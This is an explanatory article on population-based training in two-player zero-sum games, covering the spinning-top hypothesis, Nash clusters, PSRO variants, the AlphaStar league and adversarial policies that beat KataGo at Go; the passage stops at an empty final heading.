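A two-player zero-sum game always has a safe strategy, but agents that keep responding to each other's latest choice may cycle, as in matching pennies, and never reach it. Training against several opponents at once can prevent this, if there are enough of them. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved several results about how many are needed and proposed a hypothesis about the games that people like to play.

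### Strength and cycles

A game is transitive if strategy A beats strategy C whenever A beats B and B beats C. In such a game, an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest opponent keeps improving, so self-play is enough. In rock-paper-scissors, which is non-transitive, the same agent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its latest opponent each time without ever improving overall.

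Most games combine the two. A chess master beats a beginner with almost any opening, but between two players of similar skill, the result may depend on whose opening happens to counter the other's. Czarnecki and colleagues call the part of a strategy's success that comes from general skill its transitive strength. One rough measure is its average result against all other strategies. (A strategy here is a policy that always makes the same move in the same situation.)

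Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that the number of strategies that counter one another in cycles varies with the level of strength. There should be few at the top, because the best players have little room for differences in style, and few at the bottom, because hardly any strategies lose to everything else. There should be a great many in between. Drawn with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, the game looks like a spinning top. They argue that popular games have this shape because people want practice to make them better but also want a choice of styles.

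If they are right, the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how wide the top is at the agent's current level.

### A champion among rock, paper and scissors

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy, the champion, which beats the other three. Training starts with a population of weak strategies and repeats these steps, which are the ones Czarnecki and colleagues used in their experiments:

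1. Score every strategy in the game against the current population, with 1 for each member it beats, −1 for each member it loses to and 0 for a draw.
2. From the strategies with a positive total, choose the weakest, judged by its average result against all strategies in the game.
3. Add it to the population in place of the oldest member.

Choosing the weakest qualifying strategy is deliberately pessimistic, because a learning algorithm often finds a small improvement before a large one. The champion has a positive total at every step until it takes over the population, but the rule selects it only if none of rock, paper and scissors qualifies.

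When the population has only one member, training never reaches the champion. If that member is rock, paper and the champion both beat it, and the rule picks paper. Scissors then replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the cycle repeats.

Two members cycle as well, though more slowly. The table lists the oldest member first and gives each strategy's total:

| Population | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Champion | Newcomer |
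|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Paper |
| Paper, paper | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Scissors |
| Paper, scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| Scissors, scissors | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Rock |
| Scissors, rock | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Rock |
| Rock, rock | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Paper |

After the sixth step, the population is rock and paper again.

A population of three can contain rock, paper and scissors at once. Each then beats one member, loses to one and draws with itself, for a total of 0. Only the champion has a positive total, so it replaces rock. Against paper, scissors and the champion, the champion scores 2 and nothing else scores above 0, so a second copy replaces paper. A third copy then replaces scissors. No strategy has a positive total against three champions, so training stops.

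Having room for three is not enough by itself. If the population starts as three rocks, paper replaces the first two. By the time scissors can qualify, only one rock is left, and the next newcomer replaces it, so the population never holds all three and keeps cycling. *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about football, where an agent that trains against opponents that are merely different from one another can still cycle.

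The result also depends on the rule for newcomers. If each newcomer has to beat every member, not just the population on average, two members are enough, because only the champion beats both rock and paper.

### Layered games

Czarnecki and colleagues' first guarantee is for games whose strategies divide into layers, with every strategy in a layer beating every strategy in the layers below. Cycles can therefore occur only within a layer. From the top down, the layers get wider or stay the same width until the widest one, and then get narrower. In the example, the champion is the top layer, and rock, paper and scissors are the layer below.

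Suppose each newcomer beats every member of the population and replaces the oldest. Proposition 3 of the paper states that training is then certain to reach the top layer if the population is large enough:

- If at least one member is already above the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the highest layer that any member belongs to.
- Otherwise, it must be at least as large as the widest layer.

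The proof tracks which layer each newcomer comes from. A newcomer must beat every current member, so it cannot come from a lower layer than the best of them. It may come from the same layer, but it cannot be a copy of a member, because a strategy only draws with a copy of itself. If newcomers keep coming from the same layer, the population eventually contains that whole layer. No strategy in the layer can beat all of it, so the next newcomer must come from a higher one. Training cannot stall before it reaches the top layer, because any strategy from a higher layer than all the members beats every one of them.

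The paper's wording lets the newcomer replace any member, but the guarantee fails if the newcomer always replaces the most recent one. Suppose a population of three consists of rock and two very weak strategies that lose to rock, paper and scissors. Paper beats all three members and replaces rock, the most recent. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. This cycle can repeat forever without either weak strategy being replaced.

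A stronger starting population can be much smaller. Suppose the layers, from top to bottom, contain 1, 3, 20 and 5 strategies. A population that starts in the bottom layer needs 20 members for the guarantee, but one that starts with a member in the second layer needs only 3. Developers can start higher by first training an agent to imitate expert players, or by giving it a search procedure that looks several moves ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that differences in starting strength explain why some game-playing programs succeeded with simple self-play while others needed large populations. They inferred where each program started from the method its developers used, so this comparison is not a test of the hypothesis.

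A developer cannot use the proposition to choose a population size, because finding the width of the widest layer means examining every possible course of the game. Anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the champion example, a population needs three members to meet it, but two are enough under the same rule.

The worst case is much worse without any assumption about the game's shape. *NashPG* (2025) notes that methods that grow a population may have to go through every deterministic strategy, whose number rises exponentially with the size of the game. In its experiments, these methods often learned more slowly than its own method, which does not build a population.

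### Nash clusters

Real games don't divide into perfect layers, because a generally weak strategy may beat a strong one that it happens to counter. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore sort strategies into Nash clusters:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The strategies it plays with some probability form the first cluster.
2. Remove them and find an equilibrium of what remains. Its strategies form the second cluster.
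3. Repeat until no strategies are left.

If there are several equilibria, the researchers use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its probabilities most evenly. In the champion example, the clusters are the same as the layers. But suppose ordinary rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy, mud, that beats rock and loses to paper and scissors. The equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. Mud averages −1/3 against it, so mud is in the second cluster even though it beats rock.

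A stronger cluster is better as a whole. If one player is limited to mixing strategies from a stronger cluster and the other to mixing strategies from a weaker one, the first can guarantee at least a draw on average.

If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population comes from a stronger cluster (Theorem 3). This holds in every finite, symmetric two-player zero-sum game, whatever its shape.

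To see why, suppose a newcomer beats every member of the population. It then beats any mixture of them, including the equilibrium mixture from when the cluster was formed. But that mixture does at least as well as a draw against every strategy still in the game at that point, both in its own cluster and in all the weaker ones. The newcomer must therefore belong to a stronger cluster that had already been removed.

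The theorem covers one step of training. It doesn't guarantee that a strategy able to beat all members of the population exists. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) points out that the theorem also doesn't guarantee that the population will contain another whole cluster after such a strategy joins.

It also doesn't cover newcomers that only beat the population on average. A population of two rocks, one paper and one scissors contains a whole cluster, but another paper can still enter because it wins twice and loses once, for a total of 1. The second rock gives rock more weight in the average than it has in the equilibrium mixture.

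### Why Go contains enormous cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that many games contain extremely long cycles. Their argument uses players who send each other signals through their moves. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information while both a win and a loss are still possible.

With n bits, a player can signal any of 2ⁿ numbers, so each of 2ⁿ strategies can have its own. The strategies can also share a table of who should beat whom. Each strategy signals its number in its opening moves, much like the handshakes of some Overcooked partners, and reads its opponent's. It then looks up the pair in the table and plays to win, lose or draw accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle in which strategy 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and so on, until strategy 1 beats the last.

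In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points. Suppose each player uses only its own half of the board, leaving the centre point empty. Each half has 180 points, and a player can fill them in 180! orders, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A player can therefore use the order to signal which numbered strategy it is playing. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and the player whose number is supposed to lose can resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with more than 300 digits.

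The same method gives 5.58 bits for noughts and crosses, which is enough to produce any pattern of results among 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors gives 0 bits, because the first move decides the result. In a video game such as StarCraft, a player who makes 60 small movements a second can send at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

An agent doesn't need to train against 2¹⁰⁰⁰ opponents to play Go well, because the strategies in this cycle are extremely weak and nobody trying to win would play them. The result still rules out storing an opponent for every possible cycle, which Yang and colleagues call an endless task. Czarnecki and colleagues add that training agents to lose to chosen opponents is unlikely to help, because there are far too many uninformative ways to lose.

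The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that they become rarer among strong players. Noughts and crosses provides some evidence that they do, without the need to sample strategies. When the signalling argument is applied only to players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, the guaranteed cycle length falls rapidly as the search gets deeper.

### Experiments with sampled agents

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape in eight small board games and StarCraft II. The board games included noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each board game, they created 2,000 agents that used standard search methods with different depths and random seeds. Almost half of the agents tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest players, at the bottom of the spinning top. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game. Every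 pair played two matches, with each agent going first once.

In all nine games, the largest Nash clusters were at medium strength, and the clusters got smaller at lower and higher strengths. The researchers then ran the same training procedure as in the champion example, starting with the weakest agents. Small populations cycled. Larger ones became stronger before getting stuck in a cycle, and above a critical size, training reached the strongest agent in almost all experiments. The critical size differed from game to game.

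These agents are a tiny sample of the possible strategies, since noughts and crosses alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ that behave differently. The training procedure also chose newcomers from the sampled agents rather than learning new ones. The StarCraft sample was a special case because its 900 agents came from the training of AlphaStar, a program whose developers trained new agents to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents lost to almost everyone because the later ones had practised against them, which could produce a narrow bottom even though no agent tried to lose.

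The shape can also come from how strategies are distributed. Czarnecki and colleagues built random games in which each strategy has a strength drawn from a bell curve and each pair of strategies gets a random adjustment. These games also look like spinning tops, because most strategies have close to average strength and the random adjustments can easily form cycles among them. A wide middle in a sample of agents may therefore partly reflect how many of the agents have close to average strength.

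Other artificial games do not have this shape. In the Elo game, each strategy has a single rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the expected result. The game is fully transitive, so a population of one is enough.

In the Disc game, each strategy is a point (x, y) in a circle of radius 1. Strategy i's payoff against strategy j is

yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ,

which is positive if i is less than half a turn anticlockwise from j. Every point except the centre therefore loses to half the circle. Czarnecki and colleagues found that no population size stopped the cycling. The formula explains why: a strategy's average payoff against a population is the same as its payoff against a single opponent at the population's average position. However many members there are, half the circle still beats them on average unless their average position is exactly the centre. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025)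 reaches a similar conclusion for agents that learn continuously, finding that a large population whose members train against one another moves much as a self-play agent does.

Requiring newcomers to beat every member would change the result. Training would stop once the members surrounded the centre, because no point would beat them all. The population would then have solved the game, even though no single member had, because some mixture of the members would average out to the centre and no opponent could exploit it.

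In Blotto, each player divides 10 units among five fields and scores a point for each field where it has more units than its opponent, minus a point for each field where it has fewer. The clusters keep getting larger as strength increases, because a strong player has to mix many arrangements of its units. An allocation such as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be arranged in 120 ways, and an opponent who knows the arrangement can beat it. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, seems to behave similarly. In games like these, becoming stronger does not reduce the number of opponents an agent needs.

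### Tests on human games

Sanjaya and colleagues later looked for the spinning top in games between people, collecting more than a billion chess games from the websites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. From Lichess they sampled 120,000 games a month from 2013 onwards. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy and worked out how each group scored against the others. Nash clusters and three-way cycles were both most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined.

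When the training procedure was run on these results, populations of 50 or more converged, and no cluster was much larger than 50. The smallest population that converged was not always the same size as the largest cluster. The procedure also barred strategies already in the population from entering again, which makes convergence easier. In the champion example, this rule would let a population of rock and paper force the champion to enter, because paper could not enter a second time.

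The large number of games makes the chess evidence for the shape look stronger than it is. Each rating group averages players with different styles, so the analysis cannot show which styles counter one another. Where two groups had never played each other, the researchers filled in the result predicted from their ratings, and such predictions never form cycles. These gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so the shape's narrow top and bottom may come partly from the method. Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles explain why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, but their data show only that most players have ratings in that range.

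*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the most cycling at medium ratings. With far fewer games, the study probably had more gaps to fill. It also reports a cycle among three versions of a program trained by self-play. But one version beat the next in only 54% of games, and each pair may have played as few as 100 games, so that result could be due to chance.

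Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), two of whom worked on the original hypothesis, later studied individual players instead of rating groups. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, they analysed 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. They split the results into a sum of Disc-like games and checked whether the largest part was transitive. By this test, both games were mainly transitive, chess more clearly so. This fits a narrow top, but data from strong players alone cannot show whether the middle is wide.

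In some games, style may matter more among strong players. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a tournament between 50 trained agents in a card game with hidden information. Among the best 20, the lower-rated agent clearly won in 26 of the 190 pairs. Chance would explain at most about five of these upsets. But they don't prove that the game has cycles, because Elo can rank players in the wrong order even in a transitive game. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 beats player 3 almost every time. Because player 2 beats player 3 so often, it can get a higher rating than player 1, who beats them both.

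### A population for Xiangqi

Li and colleagues also used a population to train a Xiangqi program, JiangJun. Their method is a form of policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of earlier policies and adds it to the population. It calculates a Nash equilibrium among the past versions and trains the newest version mostly against those with high probability in the equilibrium, rather than giving them all equal weight. To make space, it removes the version with the lowest probability, which is not necessarily the oldest.

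To estimate exploitability, the researchers trained a new opponent to beat each program. These opponents won 8.41% of games against JiangJun and 25.53% against a program trained with AlphaZero, a method that combines self-play with search. JiangJun also won 85% of its games against the AlphaZero program, so its lower exploitability may come partly from greater general skill. The comparison doesn't show how much the population contributed.

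## The StarCraft II league and the growing set of opponents

In their experiments, Czarnecki and colleagues drew each new agent in the population from a list of existing agents. Large games have no such list, so developers have to train every new opponent. They must decide which mixture of existing policies to train each one against, and whether the result is worth keeping.

### Training against past versions

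The simplest source of opponents is the agent's own earlier versions. In fictitious self-play, on which Fictitious Co-Play is based, the agent trains against them all with equal weight. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the mixture of these versions converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

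Convergence can be slow. If an agent in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, the best response is paper, which is also the best response to one rock and one paper. Scissors does as well as paper only once the history contains one rock and two papers. Each move's share of the history then keeps swinging around one third, by smaller and smaller amounts.

A more flexible method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017 and JiangJun uses in a modified form. The basic version repeats four steps:

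1. Play the policies in the set against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute a mixture over the policies, usually a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture, usually by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

The final product is a mixture, so the player draws one policy at random before each game. In rock-paper-scissors, the method needs only three policies:

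| Policies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability of that mixture | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None gains | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the small game is to play only paper, which always loses to scissors. A mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper would lose an average of only 1/3 per game to its best response, but there is no reason to choose it in the small game, which doesn't include scissors.

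Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, call the figure in the last column population exploitability. They prove that in a finite game this figure never rises as PSRO adds exact best responses, and that it reaches zero after finitely many steps. The exploitability of the equilibrium mixture, however, can rise before then.

### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They see only what their own units can see, and each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained their program, AlphaStar, in a league of 12 learning agents and the frozen copies those agents left behind:

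| Type of agent | Number | Opponents in training | When it leaves a frozen copy | Return to its starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents only | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
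| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of copies |

After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

Fictitious self-play would spend many games on opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar's agents instead meet past player B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p.

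Here x_B is the agent's win rate against B, the sum runs over all candidates C, and a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 opponents and always loses to one other. With equal weights, that opponent gets 1% of the games, and learning to beat it would raise the agent's average win rate by at most one percentage point. With p = 2, that opponent gets about 80% of the games.

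When a main exploiter is winning less than 20% of its games, it often plays older main agents, which give it easier practice. The league weights these opponents by f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's probability of winning, to favour those near its own level.

### Why a weak exploiter can be useful

Exploiters are trained to find weaknesses that the main agents can then train away. They never play for the league in public, so it doesn't matter if most opponents can beat them. In matching pennies, a player who always shows tails is easy to beat, but still exposes an opponent who shows heads too often. Similarly, an early all-out attack in StarCraft may fail against prepared opponents but still expose an agent that hasn't learned to defend against it.

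An exploiter that had to beat every player would take much longer to train and might drop the one strategy that works. Main exploiters therefore train only against the main agents. Each time a copy of a main exploiter is added to the league, the exploiter resets to its starting network so that its next attempt may find a different strategy. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, so the league exploiters' weaknesses can remain.

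Over the 44 days of training, the main exploiters became less successful, while the main agents did better against 17 held-out strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The equilibrium mixture of the whole league also gave most of its weight to recent players, which suggests that the agents were not just cycling through the same strategies.

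### What the human games supplied

Vinyals and colleagues first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Every agent in the league started from these networks rather than from random play.

Flying units are an example of why agents need human games. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse if it builds aircraft and handles them badly, so reinforcement learning discourages the attempt. Discovering a good air strategy by chance would take a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Playing more opponents doesn't help if none of them has discovered such a strategy either.

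During league training, agents lost reward when their choices departed from those of a network trained to imitate human players. In some games, main agents also received a target taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it, so each main agent had to practise many strategies.

### AlphaStar against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. The final agents were rated at Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. They won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. The networks trained only by imitation had ranked above 84% of players.

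In those games, AlphaStar played people who mostly met it once. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the games don't directly measure how well it would perform against an opponent who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. The agents on Battle.net were also individual main agents, so the theory about equilibrium mixtures doesn't apply to them.

### How much the league contributed

To separate the league's effect from everything else, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and 10 billion training steps. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test agents. They also compared whole leagues by letting each play its equilibrium mixture against another's:

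| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three types | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters added 284 points to the main agents' rating and made a much larger difference to the league as a whole. Some of the rating gain may come from the choice of test agents, because 20 of them were league exploiters from the full training run. Exploiters are also extra agents to train, so the leagues that included them probably used more computation.

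A second experiment used only main agents and changed how they chose opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
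| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone reached almost the same rating as the half-and-half mix, but the agent forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. Adding past opponents mainly prevented this forgetting. Agents that trained only against past opponents improved slowly and reached a rating of 1,143, compared with 1,519 for self-play alone. That difference is larger than any gain from adding the exploiters.

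Human games had an even larger effect in these experiments. Without them, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" program. An agent that started from the imitation network but made no further use of human play reached 1,020, not much above the imitation network's own 936. The league was therefore one of several things AlphaStar needed.

### Choosing who trains against whom

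An interaction graph can represent such arrangements. Each policy is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A trains against B, with the arrow's weight showing how often. Self-play is one point with an arrow to itself. In fictitious self-play, the newest policy has equally weighted arrows to all earlier ones. In the AlphaStar league, main exploiters have arrows only to main agents, while league exploiters have arrows to every policy.

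The choice of training opponents can also depend on results. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proposed rectified Nash response, in which policies "play to their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". The method computes the equilibrium mixture of the set, then trains a new version of each policy in that mixture against the opponents that the policy already beats or ties with. The hope is that each policy will specialise further and the set will cover more of the game.

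The measure of variety behind the method is

Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(Mᵢⱼ, 0),

where pᵢ is the equilibrium probability of policy i and Mᵢⱼ is its average result against policy j. For rock, paper and scissors, three of the nine pairs are wins, each with weight 1/9, so the measure is 1/3. A second copy of scissors leaves it at 1/3, because the copies share one probability. A policy that merely loses in an unusual way adds nothing, as the equilibrium gives it no weight.

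In Blotto and a continuous version of it, rectified Nash response produced stronger populations than ordinary PSRO, and both did far better than self-play. But rectified Nash response can stop too early. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy that wins 0.4 against each of the other three, and the set so far contains only rock, paper and scissors. Rock trains against scissors and itself, and already averages 0.5 against those two. The fourth strategy would average only 0.4, so rock remains the best response. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the method adds nothing, although the fourth strategy beats every policy in the set. Ordinary PSRO would find the fourth strategy at once, because it earns 0.4 against the equilibrium mixture while the other three earn 0.

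Yao and colleagues also note that the method may not reach an equilibrium. In their test on Goofspiel, a card game in which players simultaneously bid cards for prizes, ordinary PSRO won 61% of its games against the method.

### Different behaviour and different results

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, add two bonuses to the reward for beating the current mixture of opponents. One is for behavioural diversity, which is how much a new policy changes the situations that arise and the actions taken in them. In large games, they estimate this by training a network on situations and actions from existing play. The new policy earns extra reward where the network predicts poorly, because poor predictions suggest that the situation or action is unfamiliar.

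Response diversity gives each policy a row of average results against the existing opponents, and a new policy's bonus is the squared distance from its row to the nearest mixture of the old policies' rows. Suppose two old policies have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A new policy that draws with both opponents has the row (0, 0), which an equal mixture of the old rows already gives, so its bonus is 0. A policy that beats both has the row (1, 1) and a bonus of 2, but a policy that loses to both has the row (−1, −1) and the same bonus. Yao and colleagues warn that if this bonus has too much weight, a policy can gain by losing.

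Liu and colleagues tested the combination on a table of results between 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. The task is to choose a small set of these policies whose mixture is hard to beat. Because the table already contains the results, they could measure exploitability exactly without playing any StarCraft. Their method reached the lowest exploitability of those they compared. In simulated football, it also had the best average goal difference against built-in opponents.

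A third test was less favourable. In an artificial game with both cycles and differences in strength, the combination had an exploitability of 0.1326, while the same algorithm without either bonus had 0.1321. With the behavioural bonus alone, exploitability rose to 0.411. The combination did produce a slightly better population when measured by the result its best mixture could guarantee. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights of the bonuses extensively for each experiment, so a developer who applies them to a new game may not do as well.

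### The policy hull

Yao and colleagues argue that variety in results is the wrong target, because it depends on which opponents happen to be in the table. They prefer to enlarge the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the policies in the population. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability of any mixture in the hull, so enlarging the hull cannot raise it.

They show the difference with a game in which one player has stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors as well as the ordinary ones. Each stronger version gets the ordinary version's results, except that it beats the ordinary version where two ordinary ones would draw. The player has ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The opponents in the table play rock, paper or an equal mixture of them. The player can add one of two policies:

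| Policy to add | Result against rock | Against paper | Against the mixture | Response diversity | Guaranteed result after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | None | 1/3 |
| Half rock, half strong rock | 1/2 | −1 | −1/4 | Positive | 1/5 |

Against the opponents in the table, strong scissors gets the same results as the ordinary scissors the player already has, so it earns no bonus. Its advantage is that it beats ordinary scissors, which none of these opponents plays. With all three strong versions, the player can mix them equally and average 1/3 against any opponent. Without strong scissors, the player can guarantee only 1/5. The half-and-half policy earns a bonus but is useless, because strong rock does at least as well against every opponent.

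A larger hull doesn't always help. For example, the strategy mud beats rock and loses to paper and scissors. Adding mud to a set that contains only rock enlarges the hull, but paper beats both, so population exploitability stays at 1. Enlarging the hull is guaranteed only not to make the population worse, while a population with a higher response diversity score can be worse.

To enlarge the hull, Yao and colleagues reward a new policy for its distance from the nearest mixture of existing policies. The distance is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actions the two choose in the situations that come up. By this measure, strong scissors is new even when its results are not. On the 888 AlphaStar policies, their method reached lower exploitability than the other methods, including Liu and colleagues' combination. In Goofspiel with eight cards, it won 58% of games against ordinary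 PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash response.

### Checking the set before adding to it

A bonus for distance is still an indirect way to lower exploitability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, estimate the effect of each addition directly. Their method, Global PSRO, works in rounds:

1. Choose several mixtures of the current policies. One comes from a standard rule, such as the Nash equilibrium, and the rest are random.
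2. Train a response to each mixture. One network learns them all, with the mixture as an extra input.
3. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be if the set included it.
4. Add the response that gives the lowest estimate, along with a best response to the least exploitable mixture of the enlarged set.

PSRO usually computes the mixture with a rule that uses only results among policies already in the set. The paper also proves that, for any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy.

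The proof builds the game around the rule. Since the rule ignores strategies outside the set, the results for those strategies can be chosen later. Each time the set needs a new strategy, the proof adds one that is the best response to the current mixture and beats all the earlier ones. The last strategy beats all the others, so always playing it is an equilibrium, but PSRO finds it last. With 100 strategies, PSRO needs at least 99 additions, while a rule designed for that particular game needs three.

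That faster rule depends on knowing the whole game, which is impossible in practice. Global PSRO gets some of the missing information by training opponents from outside the set. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can avoid the worst case in some of these games, although the expected number of steps depends on how often a random mixture leads to a useful response. The games are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary games have the same problem.

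Their experiments used poker variants, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. In the largest, Goofspiel with 13 cards, they compared Global PSRO with ordinary PSRO and with Yao and colleagues' diversity bonus, under four rules for choosing the mixture. All methods had the same number of training steps. These are the estimates of population exploitability at the end:

| Rule for the mixture | Ordinary PSRO | With the diversity bonus |
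|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Global PSRO reached 0.046. The diversity bonus clearly helped with two of the rules, but the differences for Nash equilibrium and AlphaRank were small compared with the variation between runs. The choice of rule mattered at least as much as the bonus.

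In Kuhn poker, the smallest of the games, ordinary PSRO with the Nash rule did slightly better than Global PSRO. A few policies soon represent nearly all the possible strategies in such a small game, so Global PSRO's extra checking adds little.

Variety is still useful in Global PSRO as a source of candidates. When Zhang and colleagues added a diversity bonus to the training of candidates, results improved overall, most in Leduc poker, which is played with a six-card deck. But when they kept the varied candidates and picked one at random, much of Global PSRO's advantage disappeared. Using only the standard candidate hurt results similarly.

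## Go and Stratego without a league

AlphaStar and Global PSRO train against a growing set of opponents. Other programs have become very strong by training only against themselves, often with a search that looks ahead during the game. In Go, such programs are far stronger than any professional, but people can learn a trick that beats them. In Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, one such program beat the most successful human player by a wide margin.

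### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to examine possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

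The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It also beat the unpatched KataGo:

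| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searches 10 million, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

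The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle. This shows that a program near the top can still lose to one near the bottom. The cycle is consistent with Czarnecki and colleagues' idea that cycles are rare among strong players, because two of the three are weak.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary places a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

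People can beat KataGo with the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against KataGo and four other programs. The adversary itself won 6.1% of games against one of those four, Leela Zero, without having trained against it.

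### Attempts to fix it

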